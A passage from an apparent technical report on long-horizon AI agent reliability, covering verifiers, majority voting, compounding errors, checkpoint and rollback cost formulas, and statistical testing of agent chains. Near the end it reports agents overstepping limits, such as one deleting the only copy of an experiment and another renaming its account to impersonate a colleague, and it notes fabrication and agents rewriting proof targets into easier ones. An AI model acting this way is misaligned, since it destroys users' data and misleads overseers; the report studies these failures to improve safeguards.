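| Different model | Similar training and many common mistakes | A plausible error that both models make |
| Same model | Everything except the prompt and the random draws | A mistaken belief |

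This ranking covers shared errors, not overall accuracy. Three simple tests may let through more wrong programs than a capable model would, and using both may work best.

A check can be wrong even if it shares nothing with the solver. If a test contains the wrong expected result, it rejects every right answer, so retrying until the test passes can only end in a wrong one. In the coding-agent version of the 1986 experiment, the specification described an angle ambiguously, and the reference program rejected a defensible reading of it. An agent that kept sampling until its results matched the reference would have settled on the other reading, whether or not the specification's writer intended it.

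### Formal proof

Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as perfect verifiers. In a language such as Lean, a program checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step follows. Unless the checker has a bug, a wrong proof can't pass, so a long proof that passes is as reliable as a short one. The checker may reject an incomplete proof of a true statement, but that only means another attempt is needed.

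Two results from October 2026 show that formal checking can verify long AI-generated proofs. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, in the same month. The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. One wrong step would invalidate either argument, so checking every step in Lean gives assurance that agreement among any number of models could not.

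The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a writer who uses "a − b = 0" to mean that two natural numbers are equal also includes every case in which a is smaller than b.

Retrying can make this worse. An agent that is allowed to rewrite the formal statement whenever it fails to find a proof will tend to end up with a version that is easier to prove than the original. Someone other than the solver should therefore finalize the statement before the search begins. Reading the statement is usually much less work than reading the proof. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the simpler proofs that Fortnow mentions give separate evidence that the result is the intended one.

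Most of an agent's work has no formal statement. A proof checker can confirm that a sorting program always sorts, but not that a summary includes what matters or that a search used the right source.

### Models as verifiers

When no proof or test is available, the verifier is usually another model. Lu and colleagues compared 37 open models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. They measured a verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that were right, minus the solver's accuracy without a check. The gain was largest when the verifier came from a different family than the solver, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. It also shrank as the solver's and verifier's answers became more alike.

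Models that were better at solving problems were no better at improving their own answers. They were more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. The gains also varied by subject and were largest in mathematics and logic.

Part of the explanation may be that newer models already check their work as they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. A second check by the same model may therefore repeat one it has already made.

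Self-checking looks more effective in one result with a much stronger model. Zhao and colleagues linked competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, in which each problem used the previous answer. When GPT-6 Astra received only the information needed for each problem and then checked its own answer, it got every link right in all 70 chains. It got every link right in 64 chains when it solved each chain in a single call, and in 65 when it worked step by step with the full history in its prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the prompts differed too. Seventy successes are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% per chain.

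### Comparing answers where they diverge

A model can also be a more useful verifier when it answers a narrower question. Yang and colleagues built AgentAuditor for cases where the majority is wrong. It splits each agent's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, so that the solutions form a tree in which agents share a path until their reasoning diverges. A model then judges each fork rather than whole solutions. It sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, and chooses the branch with the better arithmetic, logic and use of the problem's conditions.

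The model also receives the number of agents supporting each branch, which could lead it to follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on pairs of right and wrong branches, balanced so that the amount of support didn't reveal which was right.

AgentAuditor was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of problems. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, it was right on 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of harder competition problems. The auditor came from the same model family as the agents, so different training doesn't explain its advantage. A model that solved those school problems afresh instead of comparing branches got only 35% of them right.

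The auditor also overturned some correct majorities, about 3% of them in school mathematics and 8% in the competition problems. In school mathematics, it therefore improves on voting only if there are at least 4 cases it could correct for every 100 where the majority is already right. Its advantage shrank with stronger agents. On school mathematics, it gained three to four points with a small Llama model but less than one point with a Qwen model whose votes were already right more than 92% of the time.

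AgentAuditor showed a larger limitation on two sets of factual questions. With three agents per question, it raised accuracy from 29.8% to 34.2% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and from 59.9% to 63.4% on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. But in 83% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue, and 76% on TriviaQA, none of the three agents had given the right answer. The auditor corrected 65% of the remaining errors on MuSiQue. Those corrections alone should have added 7.7 points, but accuracy rose only 4.4, so the auditor must have lost about 3.3 points by overturning correct votes.

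All three agents gave the same answer on 40% of the MuSiQue questions, and that answer was right only 38% of the time. The auditor left these answers unchanged because there was no disagreement to resolve. Correcting the wrong ones would require new evidence, such as another search or a different source.

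## Errors carried forward, checkpoints and rollback

Once an agent accepts a wrong answer, every later step uses it as input. Suppose an agent's running total is 140 when it should be 150, and the next number is 7. Every sample that adds correctly returns 147. If voting requires a three-vote lead, it stops after three unanimous votes and passes on the wrong total. The three new samples give no new evidence about whether 140 was right.

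A vote protects only its own step. Later votes can't correct an error inherited from an earlier step or restore information missing from a handoff note.

Past errors can also make new ones more likely, because a language model tends to continue a text in the way it began. This makes a chain less likely to recover after an error, but doesn't affect a chain with no errors.

### Errors in a running sum

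Sinha and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and gives the new total without reasoning first.

Of seven open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, which corresponds to an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over many turns when they did only one of these tasks, but they had trouble keeping a running total while doing both.

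Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to its current total, so an inherited error didn't count as a new one. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which shows the effect of a long context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

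The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they too got worse as more errors appeared in it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in models trained to reason. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Their training may have taught them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deleted their reasoning from earlier turns, and the reasoning that Sinha and colleagues inspected didn't refer back to old answers. Prompting the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

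Asking the Gemma3 models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the longer answers filled their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked much better, which supports MAKER's use of short prompts. It worked in this task because the next turn needs only the latest total and the dictionary.

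### Voting with the same number of tokens

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether voting could replace reasoning. At each turn, they drew several direct answers from Gemma3 12B and took the majority. They chose the number of samples so that voting used about as many tokens as one answer with step-by-step reasoning. Voting gave only a small improvement, far less than reasoning did.

The comparison with reasoning used two words per turn. Without reasoning, none of the Qwen3 or Gemma3 models could handle two words reliably, so the right total was probably not the most common answer. More votes can't help on steps where the most common answer is wrong.

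Voting also helped little with one word per turn. This is more surprising because Gemma3 12B was almost perfect on the first turn, and voting would have removed nearly all errors at such a low rate if they had been independent. Samples of such short answers may have repeated the same mistakes, as with one-word verdicts. Sinha and colleagues did not report how often the votes agreed, so this explanation is untested.

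The result applies to a small model from 2025 that answered without reasoning. Some models at the time could handle much longer sums. When allowed to reason, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models' votes may also differ more, as they did in Li and Hai's test.

### Later tests with newer models

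*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that the difficulty of each update matters. The same Qwen3 models that had failed to keep the running sum could keep a written counter, which only goes up by one each time. But inserting blocks of text into the context harmed the counter far more than it harmed the processing of each new item.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested how models answer a question after seeing a wrong answer to it, presented as their own earlier reply and not marked as wrong. On spatial reasoning problems, this reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37%. Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning, so a limited amount of reasoning doesn't eliminate the effect. Seeing a wrong answer to the same question may mislead a model more than seeing errors in earlier turns of a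 sum.

The effect on voting is clearest in seven smaller models that answered four-option, graduate-level science questions. After seeing the same wrong option ten times, the models chose it in 75% to 99% of their wrong answers, compared with a third by chance.

Nam and colleagues also drew 50 samples per question and measured the spread of answers as entropy, which is 0 if all samples agree and 2 if they divide evenly among four options. Entropy started between 0.58 and 1.30, depending on the model. After ten repetitions of a wrong answer, it was below 0.04 for five of the seven models, so nearly all the samples for a question agreed.

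A model's original accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of its accuracy after it had seen wrong answers. Once a mistake is in the context, most samples can therefore be wrong on a step that a vote would normally get right. This is a reason to remove a rejected answer from the prompt before resampling and keep only useful evidence, such as the message from a failed test.

### Where errors enter agent runs

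Real agent runs show similar clusters of errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. For the first two fields, it used labels that mark every step as right or wrong, given what the agent knew at the time.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
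| Chance of error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Ratio of the two | 13.7 | 10.9 |
| Tasks solved after a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

Rahman and colleagues call the ratio of the two error rates the stickiness ratio. A high ratio doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because hard tasks have more errors throughout. Suppose that 95% of runs have an error rate of 1% per step and the other 5% have a rate of 50%, with all errors independent within a run. The chance of an error is then about 2% after a right step and 37% after a wrong one, although no error influences another. The experiments with altered histories are better evidence of a causal effect, because they changed the earlier answers and kept the task the same.

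The measured rates also imply that a series of wrong steps is usually short. If a wrong step is followed by another 40.4% of the time, a series lasts 1/(1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps, on average. At 58.1%, it lasts about 2.4 steps. Agents soon take correct steps again, but the damage from the earlier error can remain. In 84% of failed runs in these two fields, the final step was right when judged on its own.

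Feedback from the environment seems to explain much of the difference in recovery. Software engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved most tasks, because failing tests exposed errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback to help them fix it. Without an error message, agents noticed their first mistake in about one run in seven.

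In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 1,184 failed runs of agents working in a computer terminal. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. By about step 12, half of the runs had reached a point after which the agent never got back on course. The first visible sign of failure came at around step 16.

In one run, an agent tried at step 2 to enter a code repository's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the problem only at step 23, when a command reported that the folder was not a repository. Voting on how to write each page could not have prevented this, because every voter would have started from the same false belief about the folder.

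In the same study, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of 610 successful runs. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that after agents had recovered from one error, they recovered from 56.8% of later errors without help. The rate was 76.0% when the later error was of the same type and 47.5% when it was of a different type. Past errors in the context can therefore help when the context also shows how the agent fixed them.

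### Which errors a vote could have caught

Votes have to come at the step where the error enters. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Claude, an AI model, read each run and recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median position of that fault was 18% of the way through the run.

No run was repeated from that point, so the study can't show how often a vote would have prevented the failure. The types of fault still suggest where voting on the original step might help.

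| How the failure began | Runs | Could a vote on that step help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 40 (42%) | Only if samples usually choose better |
| Fabricated fact, result or input | 25 (26%) | Perhaps, if samples invent different things |
| Misread or overlooked observation | 10 (11%) | Probably, if it was a slip |
| Faulty coordination between agents | 8 (8%) | Only before the faulty message goes out |
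| Faulty tool, task description or environment | 12 (13%) | Usually not |

Fabrication is a special case because the right answer may not be available. If an agent never looked up a date, five samples may contain five different invented dates. A vote can't find the right one, but the disagreement can trigger a lookup. If all five samples contain the same plausible invented date, the vote hides the problem. Wang and colleagues judged that a rule against storing facts without a source would have been the most direct remedy for most of the fabrications.

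Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough to prevent the failure in 35 of the 95 runs (37%). In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. Restoring the state gives the model another try, so 37% is a rough guide to how many failures new samples might avoid. Voting could have prevented fewer, because the right answer must also be the most common one. All these figures rest on an AI model's judgments, and Wang and colleagues had no second set of human labels to compare them with.

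More evidence would have helped in many runs, but in 72% of the failed runs the record already contained something that contradicted the error before the run ended. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they sometimes changed their next action but never fully removed the false belief or faulty plan behind the error. Rollback works only if the agent returns to a state without the error.

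### How often to check

Checking every step limits the damage but can use a lot of resources. Zhao and colleagues, who also proved the bounds on the number of votes, calculated the best interval between checks. In their setup, the agent works through k steps, then checks the result. If the check fails, it returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the k steps.

Let each step cost one model call and be wrong with probability e, and let each check cost as much as c calls. Suppose that the errors are independent and the check is perfect. One attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c, and it succeeds with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. The average number of attempts is therefore (1 − e)⁻ᵏ. A chain of n steps has n/k segments, so its average cost is

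T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − e)⁻ᵏ

Short segments need many checks, while long segments waste more work when they fail. Per step, the checks cost c/k and the repeated work costs about ek when errors are rare. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives

k ≈ √(c/e)

For larger error rates or more expensive checks, the exact formula is more accurate. Setting the derivative of ln T(k) to zero gives k(k + c) = c/β, where β is −ln(1 − e), and therefore

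k = ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c)

The best whole number is the one just below or just above this value. With an error rate of 1% and a check that takes one call, the value is between 9 and 10. The table gives the average number of calls for a 1,000-step chain.

| Steps between checks | Cost in model calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,020 |
| 10 | 1,216 |
| 100 | 2,759 |
| 1,000 | 23 million |

If the only check is at the end, the agent must restart the whole chain after any error. Checking every ten steps takes only 22% more work than running the chain once. First-to-ahead-by-k voting would need about 2,000 calls for a 90% chance of success, and only if the votes were independent.

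The square-root rule resembles one that J. W. Young derived for checkpoints in conventional computing, where the best interval is √2 times as long. Young's interval is longer because a crash is noticed immediately and destroys half a segment of work on average. An agent's error stays hidden until the check, so the whole segment is lost.

The rule also assumes that a check takes the same amount of computation however many steps it covers. Running a test on a finished program may come close to this. But if a model has to read every step, the computation grows with the length of the segment. When it grows in proportion to length, longer segments don't reduce the total computation spent on checks, and more work is lost when an error forces a rollback, so it is best to check every step.

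A chain can combine imperfect checks on single steps, which use few calls, with occasional checks on whole segments. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which 5% of steps are wrong, a local check uses 0.2 calls, and a perfect segment check uses two. The local check accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Using segment checks alone takes about 1.81 calls per step. Using enough local checks to keep the failure rate of a 1,020-step chain below 5% takes 1.63. Combining one local check per step with a segment check every 51 steps takes 1.41 and leaves no errors.

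### When a segment keeps failing

Correlated errors affect rollback differently from voting. With a perfect check, a step that the model usually gets wrong delays the agent but doesn't introduce an error. Suppose one step in a ten-step segment has a 90% error rate and the others have a 1% error rate. The segment then takes about 11 attempts and 120 calls on average, compared with about 12 calls if every step had a 1% error rate. If the agent checked the hard step separately, that step would take about 20 calls. Repeated failures are therefore a reason to check more often within the segment.

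Zhao and colleagues also extend the law to errors that aren't independent. If the error rate at each step, given correct earlier steps in the attempt, stays between two limits, the average cost lies between the values of T(k) at those limits. The limits must also hold after every rollback. They may not if a rejected attempt remains in the prompt and makes the model repeat its mistake, so the agent should restore its context as well as its files.

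### Rollback with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the compounding formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. At each step, the model multiplied a number by one constant, added another and kept the last 16 digits. It was wrong on 4.9% of steps. The formula predicts that 45% of chains will succeed at that error rate, and 51 of 100 did.

In one test, a program checked the segments, and Zhao and colleagues counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. The law correctly predicted that checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps, respectively, would use the fewest total calls among the intervals they tried. With a check every four steps, each counted as one call, the predicted total was 24.4 calls per chain and the measured total was 24.2.

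They then compared several policies on 100 new chains, aiming to keep failures to 10% or less. Of the policies that met this target, rolling back every four steps used the least computation, equivalent to an average of 25.2 calls per chain, or about 1.6 per step. One of the 100 chains failed under this policy.

The check was a program that combined the constants for each segment and calculated the right result directly, so it could have done the whole task without GPT-6 Astra. The experiment confirms the cost of rollback when a reliable check exists, but not that an agent can find such a check for research or writing. The reported cost also excludes the program's own calculations and uses the price of a yes-or-no check by the model instead.

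The law predicted the average cost well, even though it assumes a constant error rate and GPT-6 Astra's varied sharply within a chain. Voting also worked in a small test with 15 votes per step, where all six chains succeeded and none of the 96 majority decisions was wrong. Steps where most of GPT-6 Astra's votes are wrong were therefore not common on this task, although 96 decisions are too few to rule out a majority error rate of up to about 3%. Fifteen votes per step also cost far more than rollback.

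### Restoring the record and the world

An agent has a record of what it has done, but its actions also have effects outside that record, for example in a database. Rollback can go wrong if it restores one without the other. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping agents mid-task, changing the record or the database, and letting GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

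In the first experiment, an earlier agent had saved a wrong value in 319 situations. Changing the record to say that the agent had saved the right value reduced the share of the next few values that the new agent got right from 50% to 44%, because the wrong value was still in place. Adding a truthful note about the mistake and the right value raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% for a note with no useful information.

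This qualifies the finding that a clean history prevents new errors. In the running-sum task, only the history needs correcting. But if an agent has written an error to a database, removing the error from its history also removes its reason to fix the database. If rollback can't undo the effect of an error, the agent needs an accurate record of that effect.

The second experiment used everyday applications such as email. After an agent had changed a database, the researchers either kept or undid the change. In both cases, they told the new agent either that the change had succeeded or that it had failed.

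| Tasks completed | Agent told that the change failed | Agent told that the change succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Change undone | 45% | 28% |
| Change kept | 38% | 49% |

In both cases, agents did better when the message was true. The messages also differed in their details, which may explain part of the effect. Still, the two cases show why every vote can be wrong after an incomplete rollback, because all the samples are based on the same false message.

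### Actions that cannot be undone

Returning to a checkpoint cannot undo some actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back.

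For such actions, each sample should only make a proposal, and the software must not carry out the winning one until it has passed the checks. A vote won't help if most samples propose the same harmful action, so the checks should use other evidence, such as whether a backup exists. For serious actions, they may need to include a person's approval.

A check on the final result can miss damage done during the run. In one case that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space, deleted a large folder containing the only copy of a long-running experiment, and then completed its task. The benchmark counted the run as a success. Their audit, in which AI models judged possible cases, found 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task and 75% irreversible. The agent acknowledged no risk in 97% of cases, and a search for suspicious commands missed 77% of them. Limiting which files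 the agent is permitted to delete would therefore be safer than relying on it to recognise the danger.

Rollback can also repeat an action that worked. Suppose a ten-step segment includes a payment, each step has a 1% error rate, and the only check comes at the end. The agent runs the segment about 1.11 times on average, so it makes about 11 extra payments for every 100 it should make. Putting a check just before the payment and a checkpoint just after it prevents later errors from triggering a second payment.

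The agent may still pay twice if the confirmation gets lost. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 was sometimes told that a database change had failed when it had in fact added a new row. The model added the row again in 51% of these runs, compared with 4% when it was told the truth. Before trying again, an agent should check whether the action took effect, for example by looking for the payment in the list of completed payments.

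Conventional software often prevents duplicates by attaching an identifying key to each request, so the receiving service ignores a second request with the same key. Wang and colleagues point out that this can fail with agents, because the model rewrites the request on each attempt. If the software derives the key from the wording, a small change produces a new key and the service accepts the duplicate. The software should assign one key to the intended payment before the first attempt, store it where rollback can't erase it, and use it for every retry.

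## Testing a chain before relying on it

Before running a long chain, developers can test the agent on a sample of the chain's steps. The simplest measure is the average error rate, but it doesn't show how many of the errors voting could remove.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented law for certifying spacecraft, in which the rules had exceptions and some exceptions had further exceptions. The model was right on 61 cases, or 90%. If errors were independent at that rate, a majority vote across nine runs would be wrong in fewer than one in 1,000 cases. But when the researchers ran the seven failed cases ten more times each, all 70 answers were wrong, so voting would have left the error rate at about 10%.

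A test of a voted chain has to measure how often several samples fail on the same step. In a chain reliable enough to be useful, these shared failures are so rare that a test of thousands of steps may not include any.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a test of N steps finds no joint failures. If the true rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ᴺ. The test rules out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate it leaves open satisfies

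(1 − r)ᴺ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N this rate is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. For small N, the exact formula is more accurate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies the exact formula to agents that earn permission to act without review, and calculates that ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 25.9%.

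A million-step chain needs an error rate of about 1 in 10 million per step to succeed 90% of the time. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30 million trials without an error. For a 1,000-step chain, it takes about 30,000 trials. In both cases the test is roughly 30 times as long as the chain, so testing single steps takes about as many model calls as testing the whole chain, which would need 29 runs without a failure to show the same reliability. One perfect run rules out only success rates below 5%.

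The bound also covers only failures that the test can detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers to check how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before interpreting a count of zero. If the scoring detects only half of the joint failures, observing none bounds their rate at 6/N instead of 3/N.

### What MAKER's advance test could show

Meyerson and colleagues ran a test of this kind before their million-step run. They picked 10,000 steps at random and had gpt-4.1-mini answer each one in two separate runs. No step was wrong in both, and they took this as a sign that the errors were independent enough for voting.

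By the rule of three, the result alone allows a joint failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 300 steps in a million. A vote that requires a lead of three can still succeed on a step where two samples fail, but the run would probably have failed if the model were wrong more often than right on even one of those 300 steps.

The test also gave few chances to see an error repeat. If about 0.1% of answers were wrong, as for short replies in the full run, the first run made about ten errors, so only about ten errors could repeat in the second. With no repeats in ten trials, the repeat rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Multiplying that by the 0.1% error rate gives about 2.6 in 10,000, close to the 3 in 10,000 from the rule of three.

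A sample of 10,000 steps had only about a 1% chance of including any given step. Step 10,241, which later needed 18 votes, had an error rate of roughly one half, so even if the sample had included it, both runs would have gotten it wrong only about one time in four. The test therefore had about a 1 in 400 chance of exposing that step. If a hundred steps in the full chain had been wrong every time, the sample would have had a 38% chance of missing them all.

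The 10,000-step test was likely to find no joint failures whether or not the chain was reliable. If the joint failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the chance of no failures in 10,000 steps is 99.9%. If the rate is 1 in 100,000, or about ten failures in a million steps, the chance is still 90%. Passing the test therefore raises the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by only about a tenth.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests that try to provoke harmful output. If none of 520 prompts produces harmful output, the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3.

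Only the full run showed whether voting was good enough for the Towers of Hanoi. The advance test was also unusually easy for this puzzle because the correct input and answer were known for every step. On other tasks, a test that gives each step a correct input doesn't measure the handoff loss that Anchan and Sen describe, so the handoffs need to be tested separately.

### Looking for the hard steps

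A better test takes several samples at each step and records how many are wrong. If j of m samples are wrong, the share of pairs in which both are wrong is

j(j − 1)/(m(m − 1))

This share, averaged over all test steps, estimates how often two votes fail together. For groups of s votes, the share is the number of ways to choose s of the j wrong samples, divided by the number of ways to choose s of all m samples. Wang and colleagues give the same formula, counting successes instead of failures, for the chance that several attempts at a task all succeed. The formula requires that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. Chen's bound on the co-failure rate also depends on a direct count of joint failures.

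Suppose two tests each take ten samples at each of 1,000 steps, and each finds 100 wrong answers, an error rate of 1%. In the first test, 100 steps have one wrong answer each, so the estimated rate of joint failure is zero. In the second, all ten answers are wrong at ten steps, so the estimated rate is 1%. Voting would work well on the steps in the first test but wouldn't help with those in the second.

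Taking more samples per step doesn't make up for testing too few steps. Taking 100 samples at each of 100 steps measures those steps' error rates well, but even if none of them is hard, up to 3% of the chain's steps could be. A design that uses fewer samples takes two at each of many steps, then draws perhaps twenty more wherever at least one was wrong. If ordinary steps have an error rate of 0.1%, the first stage flags only 0.2% of them, but 84% of the steps with an error rate of 60%.

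Testers can also take more of their test steps from states where failures are likely. Suppose that 1% of a chain's steps involve unusual states, and that the vote fails on one in 1,000 of those. A million-step chain then contains about ten such failures. A random test of 10,000 steps has about a 10% chance of including at least one. If half of the test steps come from unusual states, the chance rises to 99%. To estimate the overall failure rate, the testers then have to weight each group's results by its share of the real chain. This design is better at finding failures in unusual states but worse at ruling them out in ordinary ones, because 5,000 ordinary steps without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 6 in 10,000 among ordinary steps.

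Testers can use earlier failures to choose which states to test. In Checkers Jumping, models lost count in long rows of identical checkers, so after seeing one such error, a tester could generate many similar positions. Pushkin and Abbé also found that the hard steps often differed between models, so the test has to use the same model that will run in the chain.

Some methods try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely the model is to fail on each test query, then measures how that probability rises from the worst 1% of queries to the worst 0.1%. It extends the trend to predict the failure probability of the worst query among 100,000, using a test of only 1,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries predicted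 the worst cases in the other 70% well.

For a chain, such a forecast would estimate the chance that some step has an error rate above one half. But it would have to extrapolate much further than from 30% of a set to the rest. It also assumes that the hardest steps continue the trend of the moderately hard ones. A separate cause that makes every sample fail at once, as Chen suspects for some mathematics problems, might not show up in that trend.

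All these counts require known answers. Without them, a tester can still find some shared errors by asking about contradictory claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", worded so that exactly one is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. In tests of 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were. The method can show that a vote is unsafe, but finding no contradictions doesn't show that it is safe, because two models can make the same error consistently by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one.

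Test results can also become outdated. When Simpson and colleagues repeated their experiment a month later, most of the failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. On a set of insurance cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt and test software. An unannounced update could also add new hard steps, so developers should use a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and repeat the test when the model changes.

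### Bounds for three voting agents

Safety engineers already have methods for systems whose parts may fail together. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to a system in which three models read images of a European chemicals database and list the official hazard codes for a substance. The system keeps each code that a majority of the models report. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B each read the pages of nine substances ten times. GPT-5-mini made no errors, Gemini failed on 7 of 87 valid runs, and Qwen failed on 30 of 90.

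Tunctürk and colleagues calculate a lower and an upper bound on each model's failure rate, then combine them. If v is the chance that the voter itself fails and F the chance that at least two models fail, the system's failure rate is

v + (1 − v)F

To allow for shared causes, they assume that a fraction γ of the best model's failures occurs in all three models at once and that the rest are independent. This allowance is standard in industrial safety, where it is called the beta factor. Finally, they weight the results by the expected mix of tasks, in which 20% of substances have one hazard code and 80% have several.

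| Assumption | Bounds on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| No shared causes, voter fails 0.1% of the time | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| All of the best model's failures are shared (γ = 1) | 3.6% to 7.2% |
| Voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |
| Voter fails 10% of the time | 13.1% to 15.5% |
| Ten runs on one substance count as one trial | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |

The vote was more reliable than the weakest model but not clearly more reliable than the best one. If the voter failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini, whose bounds are 8.2% and 12.6%. Uncertainty about the task mix had a modest effect. Letting the share of single-code substances vary from 5% to 35% widened the gap between the bounds from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

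Shared causes seem to matter little in the table because the allowance treats only the best model's failures as shared, and GPT-5-mini had almost none. The two weaker models could still fail together and outvote it. If Gemini's failures all fell on runs where Qwen also failed, the vote would fail about 8% to 10% of the time, more than γ = 1 allows for. In the experiment the two never failed together, although about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. But all of Gemini's failures came from one substance and Qwen's from three others, so a different choice of substances might have given the opposite result.

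The bounds depended most on how repeated runs were counted. Ninety runs without a failure would put the upper bound on GPT-5-mini's failure rate at about 3% if the runs were independent, but counting them as nine substances without a failure raises it to about 28%. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the bounds for the vote and for GPT-5-mini overlapped almost completely, so we can't tell from the data which is better.

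The vote produced only one wrong result. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and in that case the software's rule required the two remaining models to agree, but one of them left out a code. The calculation didn't include this rule. A test of a voted chain should therefore also cover what the software does when a vote is missing.

These bounds are far too wide for a long chain. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), which the method builds on, defines reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. Based on the bounds in the table, GPT-5-mini's reliability over 1,000 tasks is between practically zero and 61%.

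### Vote margins as a warning

A voted chain can also be tested while it runs, by measuring how closely the votes agree at each step. If each vote is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, only about nine steps in a million should need more than five votes to reach a lead of three. If more do, some steps are much harder than average, and the agent can stop at those steps to run another check or ask a person.

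The next table shows how well this alarm works on steps of different difficulty, assuming there is only one wrong answer.

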